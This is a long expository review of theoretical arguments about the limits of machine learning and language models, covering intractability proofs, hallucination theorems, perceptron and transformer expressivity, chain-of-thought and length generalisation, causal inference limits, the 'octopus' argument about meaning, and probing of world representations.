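*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning to behave like a person is one of the hard problems. It imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning. The paper accepts that thinking is computation, so a suitable program exists. It also assumes, in her favour, that her data are free of error and bias and that she can use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

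The data are pairs, each with a situation, s, and something a person might do in it. Both are strings of binary digits, and n is the length of the description of a situation. Out of all possible behaviours, B, only the set Bₛ is human-like in situation s. The engineer has to find a program, A, of no more than a given length, such that

probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, chance is 1%, and the program must do slightly better than 1%. The margin can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If it is 1/n², for example, it is one in 10,000 when n is 100. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time either, as long as her chance of success also shrinks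 no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

The proof compares this task, AI-by-Learning, with an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives random examples of n-digit inputs, each with a one-digit answer, and must decide whether some short, fast program always gives the right answer or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

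Now suppose that the engineer had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours, and run the method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples.
3. Repeat both steps enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
4. If this program clearly beats a coin, conclude that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, conclude that none does.

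The method will eventually find a program that does better than chance if a perfect program exists, but no short program can pass the test if none exists. The engineer could therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution unless widely held assumptions such as P ≠ NP are false. If those assumptions hold, there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but errs in exponentially many situations. They argue that learning one ability at a time won't help, because a fast way to learn the parts and join them would be a fast way to learn the whole. They apply these conclusions to language, reasoning and perception as well as the mind in general, and claim that existing systems fall short even of the low standard in the theorem. This last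 claim is hard to believe. A model that replies sensibly to a thousand-word letter has picked one of a few suitable replies from an enormous number of possible strings, and the letter takes tens of thousands of bits to write down, so it isn't a trivially small case.

Guerzhoy explains that the proof fails because it allows a wider range of data than the problem describes. The problem describes records of human behaviour, but the proof allows any data that a fast program could generate, because Perfect-vs-Chance may supply any such data. A method that learned from human behaviour might fail completely on those other data, and then the engineer couldn't use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore works only if her method succeeds whatever the source of the examples. No method can do that, and learning from human behaviour doesn't require it.

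To show the error, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in the contest with 1,000 categories. Every step still goes through, so learning to classify those photographs would be just as impossible, yet networks have done it well since 2012. The same substitution works for telling dark images from light ones by their average brightness, which is certainly tractable, so one cannot defend the proof by claiming that the networks managed an intractable task.

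The proof establishes that every efficient learner fails on some source of data, which has essentially been known since Valiant's work in 1984. Human behaviour may or may not be such a source. Concluding from the proof that it can't be learned efficiently is like declaring a particular sudoku unsolvable because sudokus in general are hard, when some are easy because of how their clues fall. Van Rooij and colleagues described their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since they had idealised the conditions in the engineer's favour. But they also made the task harder by requiring the engineer to cope with arbitrary data, so the result isn't a lower bound.

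Guerzhoy published the objection in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal in which the theorem had appeared. Van Rooij and her colleagues do not seem to have replied directly. She and Olivia Guest repeat the claim about decoys, and cite the theorem for it, in the 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. Guerzhoy anticipates the closest thing to a defence, which is that the proof allows only data that a fast program could produce, not completely arbitrary data. If people think by fast computation, a fast program could produce human behaviour. But a fast program could also produce the brightness labels, which are easy to learn, and the output of a cipher, which is practically impossible to learn.

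To repair the proof, someone would need either a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, or a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, so records of human behaviour could in principle include ciphertext. Guerzhoy points out that if the records show the working, the task may become easy, and if they leave out both the working and the key, the failure is of no interest. Nobody would say that a machine lacked human intelligence because it couldn't guess someone's secret key. A repaired proof would also have to show that no inductive bias suits human behaviour the way convolution suits photographs.

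He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved that machine learning will reach human-level ability. They spend much of their paper arguing against people who call that outcome inevitable, and that argument doesn't depend on the theorem.

Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), adds an argument from evolution. Humans arose through a physical process, so if no such process can produce human-level language in a feasible time, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks doubting P ≠ NP would be the more reasonable choice. The argument works against the broad claim that making a mind is intractable, but less well against the theorem itself. Evolution didn't learn from a sample of human behaviour, and learning from one could be hard even if evolving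 a mind is feasible.

Guerzhoy also considers two older arguments that people can think in ways machines cannot. Jerry Fodor held that human thinking requires solving the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of knowing what a new event leaves unchanged. That problem is intractable in general, but people often forget things and overlook consequences, so there is no reason to think that they solve it exactly, and a machine needn't either. Roger Penrose relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and so must be doing something that no ordinary computer can. The usual answer is that they can see this only if they know that the system is consistent, and nobody can be sure that all of their own reasoning is consistent.

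### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Some theorems are specifically about false answers. *Hallucination is Inevitable*, published by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli in 2024, assumes that every question has one correct answer, which a program could compute, and counts any other answer as a hallucination. For any list of language models that a program can generate, the paper constructs a set of correct answers such that every model on the list gets at least one question wrong.

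For example, suppose the answers are numbers, and the correct answer to question 1 is one more than model 1's answer. The correct answer to question 2 is one more than the larger of the answers from models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, model 2 is wrong from question 2 onwards, and each model on the list is right about at most a finite number of questions. A program can compute the answers by running the models, so they satisfy the assumption.

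The proof is sound, but it applies equally to a list of symbolic programs, and to people if their thinking is computation. The correct answers in it depend on what the models output, unlike facts such as birthdays or the boiling point of water, so the theorem gives no estimate of how often a model will be wrong about questions that people ask. It also counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". In the ordinary sense of the word, a model that always gave that answer would be useless but would never hallucinate, because it would never state anything false.

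Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proved a more informative result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A model that can generate statements can also judge them, by calling a statement valid if it assigns it a high enough probability. A model that rarely generated errors would therefore be good at telling valid statements from invalid ones. Where telling them apart is difficult, the model must generate errors. Apart from some correction terms, its error rate in generating is at least twice its error rate in judging.

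A model can learn facts without a pattern only by reading them. A person's name, for example, gives no clue to their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. When many facts appear only once in a sample, the sample has probably missed many more, and the proportion that appear once is a good estimate of how much is missing.

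This bound applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. It assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the actual frequencies, which training on next-token prediction encourages. Later training can change that, and so can a design that refuses to guess. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. People also don't know birthdays they have never come across, but unlike the model, they sometimes admit it.

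Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep making false statements partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always gives a higher expected score than "I don't know". The researchers propose stating a confidence level, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the birthday guess loses about nine points on average. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above 90%. This method requires the model to estimate accurately how likely its answers are to be correct, and it reduces false statements without giving the model new knowledge.

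## What particular neural networks cannot compute or learn

No known learner can break a good cipher, but some theorems apply to only one design of network. These limits can be much stricter, but they are easier to escape because an engineer can change the design. The best-known examples are in *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert that helped to discourage funding for neural network research.

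### The perceptron theorems

A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold, θ, and 0 otherwise. The exclusive-or of two binary digits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ computes it only if four inequalities hold, one for each pair of inputs:

inputs 0 and 0: 0 ≤ θ

inputs 1 and 0: w₁ > θ

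inputs 0 and 1: w₂ > θ

inputs 1 and 1: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the middle two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the last inequality. Therefore no weights work, and training cannot find any.

A hidden layer of two units solves the problem. Unit a outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5, and unit b outputs 1 when the sum is above 1.5. The output unit gives 1 when a − b is above 0.5. If exactly one input is 1, only a is active and the answer is 1. If both inputs are 1, a and b cancel out and the answer is 0.

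Minsky and Papert's theorems are about a larger machine, in which a layer of fixed detectors responds to the points of an image and one threshold unit adds up their weighted outputs. They proved that such a machine can't compute parity, which is whether the number of lit points is odd, unless at least one detector is connected to every point. Exclusive-or is parity for two points.

The proof averages the machine over all rearrangements of the n points. Because parity depends only on the number of lit points, m, the averaged machine still computes parity, and its total depends only on m. If no detector is connected to more than k points, that total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. To compute parity, the total must be below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, below it when m is 2, and so on up to n. A polynomial that crosses a level n times has a degree of at least n,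 so at least one detector must be connected to all n points. Minsky and Papert also proved that deciding whether a figure is all in one piece takes detectors with more and more connections as the image grows. These results mattered to engineers who had hoped to build machines out of cheap, local detectors.

Larger networks of threshold units can compute any function of binary digits, as McCulloch and Pitts already knew and *Perceptrons* itself mentions, but many readers concluded that these networks had the same weakness as simple perceptrons. Researchers lacked a good way to train the hidden layers. Rosenblatt's training rule finds suitable weights for any task that a single trained layer can do, but it offers no such guarantee for hidden layers. Minsky and Papert added to the pessimism in a 1971 report to funding agencies. They wrote that almost nothing was known about networks with hidden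 layers, but that they believed such networks could do little more than a simple perceptron. In 1986, David Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that they had overcome the problem by training the hidden layers.

### One pass through a transformer

Theorems about transformers compare them with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

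TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether most of their inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The hardest operation in a layer is attention's weighted average over all positions, and a shallow circuit with majority gates can compute it. If simulating one layer takes a circuit 20 gates deep, 30 layers take a circuit 600 gates deep, whether the input has ten tokens or a million.

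TC⁰ is a large class that includes parity, sorting, and the multiplication that Bai and colleagues' network failed to learn at first. It probably does not include the problem of tracking five cups through a series of shuffles. A circuit can solve this problem by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,000 shuffles to one in ten rounds. Each doubling of the series adds a round, so the circuit's depth grows with the logarithm of the series' length. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of this kind can solve using gates with only a few inputs each. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, then no transformer can solve the cup problem in one pass for series of every length. The same is true of evaluating nested formulas such as "true and not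 (false or true)".

Most researchers think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody even knows whether TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. Lijie Chen and colleagues have proved a related limit without assuming that the classes differ. A transformer with a given number of layers can't carry out an equally long chain of dependent look-ups once the prompt is long enough. But Kurtulush (2026) calculates in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that, for a 28-layer language model, this limit applies only to prompts whose token count has more than 10³⁴ digits.

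The TC⁰ limit comes from the fixed number of layers. A recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and updates an internal record, only has to keep track of which of the 120 possible arrangements the five cups are in. People also need time for this task, and nobody could give the final arrangement after glancing at a list of 1,000 shuffles.

### Writing out the steps

A transformer that writes down the arrangement after every shuffle has to work out only one shuffle at a time. How much this helps depends on how many steps it can write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer stays within TC⁰. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can solve the cup problem. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial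 time. With no limit on the number of steps, they can run any program.

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For each step, the transformer writes down the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find what the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the current position, uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and looks up the symbol it wrote. Some of these proofs, including the one for polynomial time, use a simplified kind of attention that averages only the highest-scoring positions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) covers ordinary softmax attention.

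Kurtulush measured the effect of written steps on three openly available language models. On school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B was right 23.1% of the time when it had to answer at once and 91.1% of the time when it could write out its working. On MMLU, a test made up largely of factual questions, its score rose only from 74.1% to 78.7%. One would expect these results if writing out the working mainly helps on tasks with many dependent steps. However, they do not test the theorems, which concern inputs of unlimited length. Written steps can also lower performance, as they did on a programming test, where the same model's score fell from 74.4% to 45.7%.

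### Which procedures training can extend

The proofs about written steps concern what a model can express, not whether a model trained on 30 shuffles would be right about 60. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of length generalisation in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* and found a much lower limit.

Some proofs about transformers use C-RASP, a small programming language in which programs combine information from different positions mainly by counting. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether a string has more 1s than 0s by counting each and comparing the totals, and the same program works for strings of every length. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under an idealised model of training, transformers generalise to inputs longer than those they were trained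 on for every task that has a C-RASP program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) says that the tasks with C-RASP programs also closely match the tasks on which transformers can generalise in this way.

Kraus and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP program can produce both the chain of thought and the answer, the problem is in TC⁰. So if the usual conjecture is true, their idealised learner can't learn to track the five cups in a way that extends to series of any length, even with chain of thought.

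Counts are a poor way to store information, which helps to explain the ceiling. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* proves that a simple machine that reads the input once from left to right can replace any basic C-RASP program that uses chain of thought. The number of internal states the machine needs grows only as a fixed power of the input length. But to check whether a string of 100 letters, all a or b, reads the same backwards, such a machine must remember the first 50 letters exactly, which takes at least 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵. Each extra pair of letters doubles that number, which eventually outgrows any fixed power of the length, so no such C-RASP program can do the check for every length, although a child can do it with pencil and paper.

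The theorem assumes an idealised learner that fits every example up to the training length perfectly and then chooses the simplest transformer by a particular measure, which real gradient descent may not do. It also assumes that the model has a fixed, finite set of tokens and marks their positions in one of the standard ways. The theorem concerns generalisation to arbitrarily greater lengths, so it does not rule out a model that succeeds at twice its training length.

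Changing the design removes the limit. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* proves that C-RASP programs with chain of thought can carry out any computation if they have a suitable way of encoding the distances between tokens. Kraus and colleagues object that nobody has yet trained language models with that encoding. They keep the standard encodings and give each cell of the Turing machine's tape its own label, using more labels as the problem grows. The chain of thought records the old and new values each time a cell changes. The model can then work out what a cell contains by counting its changes, without finding the most recent entry. For example, if a cell started at 0 and has changed from 0 to 1 three times and from 1 to 0 twice, it must now contain 1.

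With unlimited labels, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine. Real models have a limited context window (the number of tokens they can take in at once), so half as many labels as the window has positions would be enough. The researchers tested the idea by training small transformers on problems of up to length 30. On parity, a network that wrote out ordinary steps failed on longer strings, but one that recorded changes was still accurate at length 60. On the cup problem, networks with labels alone succeeded at up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further. Numbering the items in the prompt also generally helped three existing language models.

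An earlier result appears to contradict the ceiling. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track shuffles by writing out its steps. In the simpler version of the task, the network receives statements such as b = +a, c = −b and a = −1, and works out in turn that a = −1, b = −1 and c = 1. In the harder version, each statement rearranges a set of objects instead of changing a sign.

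How far the learned procedure extends depends on the task. On a dial with six positions, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other, and training on short chains carries over to much longer ones. With five objects, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move a given object to a given place. In that case, the network gives some weight to irrelevant statements, and training carries over only to chains longer by a constant factor. Huang and colleagues prove that the network can go further by training on its own solutions to longer chains. Doubling the length each time takes it from 4 steps to 1,024 in eight rounds, and the process can continue up to the maximum length the setting allows.

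Kraus and colleagues explain why the two results are compatible. In the 2025 proof, every step has its own identifier, and the supply of identifiers grows with the problem, so the variable names serve the same purpose as the labels. Both papers therefore suggest that keeping track of the steps is what matters, and adding labels to a model's working seems to be an ordinary engineering task. However, the researchers supplied worked solutions in a suitable format, as in the multiplication experiments. Neither paper shows a network discovering the procedure from questions and answers alone.

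*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) uses the ceiling to argue that a transformer can't learn by itself to generalise over the structure of language. Sentences built from "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that" can express any nested formula, so judging them correctly at every depth is as hard as any problem in NC¹. The argument depends on all the assumptions behind the ceiling, and it requires correct answers at unlimited depth. Wei defends that requirement as a standard of linguistic competence, but notes that people struggle with three levels of one common kind of nesting. A machine could fall short of this standard and still understand every sentence people can.

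### Seven theories and one set of experiments

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, checked how well such theories predict what real transformers do in a single pass. They derived predictions from seven theories, some with new proofs of their own, about tasks such as parity, majority, looking up an item by its position, adding binary numbers, matching nested brackets and finding paths through a network. They then took three measurements:

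- They trained small four-layer transformers on up to 65,536 examples of each task and tested them on new examples of the same size.
- They trained transformers on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of network size and positional encoding.
- They gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off, at sizes up to 128.

A task counted as easy if a model reached 90% accuracy at the largest size. On most tasks, this threshold applied after an adjustment for guessing. The table gives the number of correct predictions.

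| Theory | What it treats as easy | Same size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Patterns in the order of symbols, without periodic counting | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits without majority gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits with majority gates | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Programs that compare counts | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
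| MPC | A fixed number of rounds of messages between computers with small memories | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | Tasks in which little information has to pass from the start of the input to the end | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Tasks in which changing one digit seldom changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

No theory explains the whole pattern. C-RASP comes closest, but it wrongly classes a simple kind of look-up as hard. In this task, the model finds the previous occurrence of the last symbol and reports what came after it, so the answer for "b c a b" is c. Small transformers learned this, and five of the 27 combinations extended it to size 256. This result is consistent with the ceiling of Kraus and colleagues, since the task lies within TC⁰, but it casts doubt on whether C-RASP marks the exact boundary of what transformers can extend to longer inputs.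 Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO treat attention as choosing particular positions instead of averaging over all of them. They therefore class majority as hard, although small transformers learned it and extended it to longer inputs.

Predictions that a task would be hard were more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. For new examples of the same size, 34 of the 40 predictions of "hard" were right, compared with only 47 of the 83 predictions of "easy". Calling all 19 tasks hard would have given 11 correct predictions, more than TC⁰ or MPC gave. A prediction of "easy" often means only that somebody has designed suitable weights by hand, or that no proof rules them out.

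A prediction that a task is hard can also be right for the wrong reason. Parity counts as hard under star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP because none of them can express it. But parity is in TC⁰, and for strings of eight digits a table of 256 answers would be enough. Each of those strings came up about 256 times in the 65,536 training examples, yet the networks got only 49.7% to 59.1% of these examples right. A network that had memorised the examples without finding the rule would have done well on them, so the most likely explanation is that gradient descent failed to find weights that would have worked. The theorem about statistical queries doesn't explain the failure either, because there was no secret choice of positions to find.

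Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real cause. Flipping any digit of a string changes its parity. In a random string of 100 digits, only about eight digits on average would change the majority if flipped. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved in 2024 that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function, small changes to its weights spoil the result. Good settings of the weights are therefore isolated points that gradient descent is unlikely to reach. Other tasks also showed signs of a training problem. The networks failed to learn to tell whether a graph contained a particular connection when they were given only the final answer, but they could learn it when the training data included an answer for every connection.

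Pretrained language models had different strengths from small networks. Small transformers had learned majority at large sizes, but the pretrained models failed on it, so the architecture can't be the reason. The pretrained models could, however, tell whether a graph contained a particular connection. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions included binary addition and nested brackets. Altabaa and colleagues think the unusual answer format probably caused the bracket failures. None of the seven theories covers these results, because they all describe a single pass through the network.

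## Whether learning to predict produces knowledge of causes and meaning

The theorems about transformers concern what a network can compute from its input. Two other arguments for a limit concern the training data. One is that nobody can learn what causes what just by watching, and the other is that nobody can learn what words mean just by reading. If either argument is right, it applies to networks of every size and design, because no learner can extract information that the data don't contain.

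### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first, seeing, covers what an observation indicates, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. The second, doing, covers the results of actions, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

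Suppose that two coins, X and Y, each come up heads half the time and always agree. Perhaps X causes Y, through some device that turns Y to match. Perhaps a hidden magnet turns both. Someone who only watches will see the same thing in either case and can predict Y perfectly from X. The difference appears when someone takes hold of X and sets it to heads, which Pearl writes as do(X = heads):

if X causes Y: P(Y = heads | do(X = heads)) = 1

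if the magnet causes both: P(Y = heads | do(X = heads)) = 1/2

A network that learned to predict the coins could reach the lowest possible loss in both cases without telling the cases apart, and a million more observations wouldn't help.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that this problem is general. It describes a system by its mechanisms, each of which sets one variable according to other variables and hidden factors. An intervention replaces one mechanism with a fixed value. For every system of this kind, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the observed variables are related at all, the second system can be one in which a single hidden factor sets all of them, as the magnet does.

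Even when two variables are statistically unrelated, one could influence the other in a way that never appears in the data. Suppose that half of all patients take a treatment, half recover, and the two are uncorrelated. The treatment might still be able to cure half of the patients who now stay ill, if the patients it would cure never take it. For example, there could be two independent hidden traits, each present in half of patients. Patients take the treatment if they have both traits or neither, and they recover if they have the first. The treatment would also cure anyone with only the second trait, but those patients never take it. Giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

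A correlation can also have the opposite sign to the causal effect. In another of the chapter's examples, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Doctors mostly give the drug to people with high blood pressure, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop high blood pressure. The drug saves everyone who has the resistance and kills everyone who lacks it. If everybody took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did.

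Even experiments don't settle questions on the third level. Suppose a perfect trial finds that half of the patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and kill the other half, who would otherwise have recovered. If a patient took it and died, he would have died anyway in the first case, but in the second the treatment killed him. No trial can distinguish these cases, because nobody can both take the treatment and not take it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove, as part of the causal hierarchy theorem, that almost every system has some question of this kind that experiments leave open.

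They class ordinary learning from examples as seeing, and reinforcement learning as doing. They note that a learner confined to one level cannot get the answers at a higher one, however much data or computation it has. This is a limit in principle in the strict sense. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers impossible for any system that learns only associations.

### The octopus on the cable

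The argument about meaning has a similar structure. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from its meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. Those intentions are about something outside language, as the intention behind "Open the window!" is about a window. The relation consists of pairs of expressions and intentions, but a model trained only on text receives only the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that such a model cannot learn meaning even in principle.

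They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the remaining speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only answer "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful advice because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world.

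The story treats two abilities as one, though they depend on different evidence. Picking a coconut out of a pile of objects requires some experience of what things look like, while giving advice about bears requires knowing how bears behave, which people have written a great deal about. The octopus had overheard only two people chatting, but it would have come across survival guides if it had tapped every cable in the world.

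Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models produce sensible advice, so the bear was a poor example. But these models aren't a pure test of the argument, because developers train them on people's ratings, and often on images, as well as text.

Text can also contain evidence about things outside the text. Bender and Koller imagine a model that is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any sample inputs or outputs, and so never learns what the programs do. But programmers often publish tests alongside their code, and a test specifies what a program should return for a given input. A model trained on the tests therefore has evidence about the program's behaviour, even though the tests are text.

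If meaning is by definition a link to things outside language, then a system trained only on text lacks at least part of it. But this limit comes from the kind of data, and a designer can remove it by adding a camera or a robot arm. Bender and Koller acknowledge that large language models may become important parts of a system that understands language. Their argument therefore gives little support to the claim that statistical learning in general is limited.

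### What a passive learner can still find out

The causal hierarchy theorem is harder to get around, but it applies to people too. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of students who spend the least time on problem sets and get the best grades. It doesn't follow that struggling students should work less, since the able ones may finish sooner. Collecting more grades won't settle the matter. That takes background knowledge or a different kind of data, which people often get in daily life by acting. Someone who wonders whether a switch controls a lamp can flip the switch and see. Machines can do the same. Reinforcement learning depends on such trials, and a language model that changes a line of code and reruns the program is experimenting on it.

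Observation can also reveal some causes to a learner that prefers simple explanations. Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two independent coins shows heads. Each coin correlates with the bell but not with the other coin. If the bell controlled both coins, they would normally correlate with each other, and only an exact cancellation could hide the correlation. A learner that rules out such coincidences can conclude that the bell doesn't control the coins. Bareinboim and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions of this kind, a learner can often recover parts of a causal structure from observation alone.

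You can't always tell which way causation runs by choosing the simpler explanation. Suppose three binary digits, X, Z and Y, form a chain in which the first is random and each of the others copies the one before it with a 10% chance of error. The chain could run from X to Y or from Y to X, and the two versions are equally simple and produce the same statistics. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 in 82% of cases if the chain starts at X, and in only 50% if it starts at Y. Seeing which digit changed first would give a learner a good clue, and Lange and Kording list the order of events among the cues that people use.

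Another reply is that language models learn from more than observational data. Their training text includes laboratory reports, accounts of how people fixed their computers, and many other records of someone changing something and seeing what happened. An experiment's result is evidence about causes even for a reader who didn't perform the experiment. Sceptics answer that a model can only recite the causal facts in its training text. If they are right, a model should fail on causal links that the text doesn't contain.

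*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a small transformer-based agent. In each episode the agent faced a new system of five variables, A to E. It could first set each variable and see how the others responded, and was then told to make one of them as high as possible. The researchers trained it only to imitate a program that experimented on every variable in turn and then chose the best action. In the training systems D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test D was the strongest influence on E.

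The agent's score was still close to the best possible. Its choices matched the best choices significantly more often than the choices of four simpler strategies did, two of which relied on correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations it had not seen before. It had learned a way of finding causes that also worked for causes absent from its training.

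Explanations in words also helped. In a game with coloured and textured shapes, the rewarded object was sometimes unusual in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents couldn't tell from the game alone which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about either shape or texture later chose objects by the feature their explanations had mentioned.

The researchers then gave a text version of a related game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The model had to experiment to find out which feature determined the reward. In the four examples in its prompt, the answer was always one of two features, and in the test it was the third. Chinchilla succeeded, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

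These results don't contradict the theorem, because the demonstrations contained interventions and the agents could intervene during the test. Agents that could only observe during the test failed. The systems were also small and had no feedback loops, and the demonstrations came from a program that could already experiment. But Pearl had argued, in a passage Lampinen and colleagues quote, that a system that only optimises some property of its data stays on the first level, whatever the property. That is true for data about coins that nobody touches but not for data that record what people did and why, and most of the text language models are trained on is closer to the second kind.

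### Board positions inside a network

A separate question is whether learning to predict data makes a network represent the things that produced the data. Researchers often investigate this with a probe, a small second model that they train to extract some fact from the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing an input.

The best-known case involves Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in records of games. Each move was just a token for one of 60 squares. The network was given neither the board nor the rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. A probe, a separate classifier trained on the network's activations, could recover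 whether each square was black, white or empty.

That alone proves little, because the list of moves completely determines the board. Any activations that preserve the moves also contain the board in a sense, and a powerful enough probe could compute the board from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the original study, because its successful probes were non-linear. Linear probes, which can only compare weighted sums of the activations and so do very little computation, gave poor results in that study.

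Li and colleagues therefore also altered the activations in the middle of a game until the probe read a different board, for example with one disc changed from black to white. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board instead of the real one. This intervention is much stronger evidence than observation alone, because it shows that the network uses the representation when it predicts.

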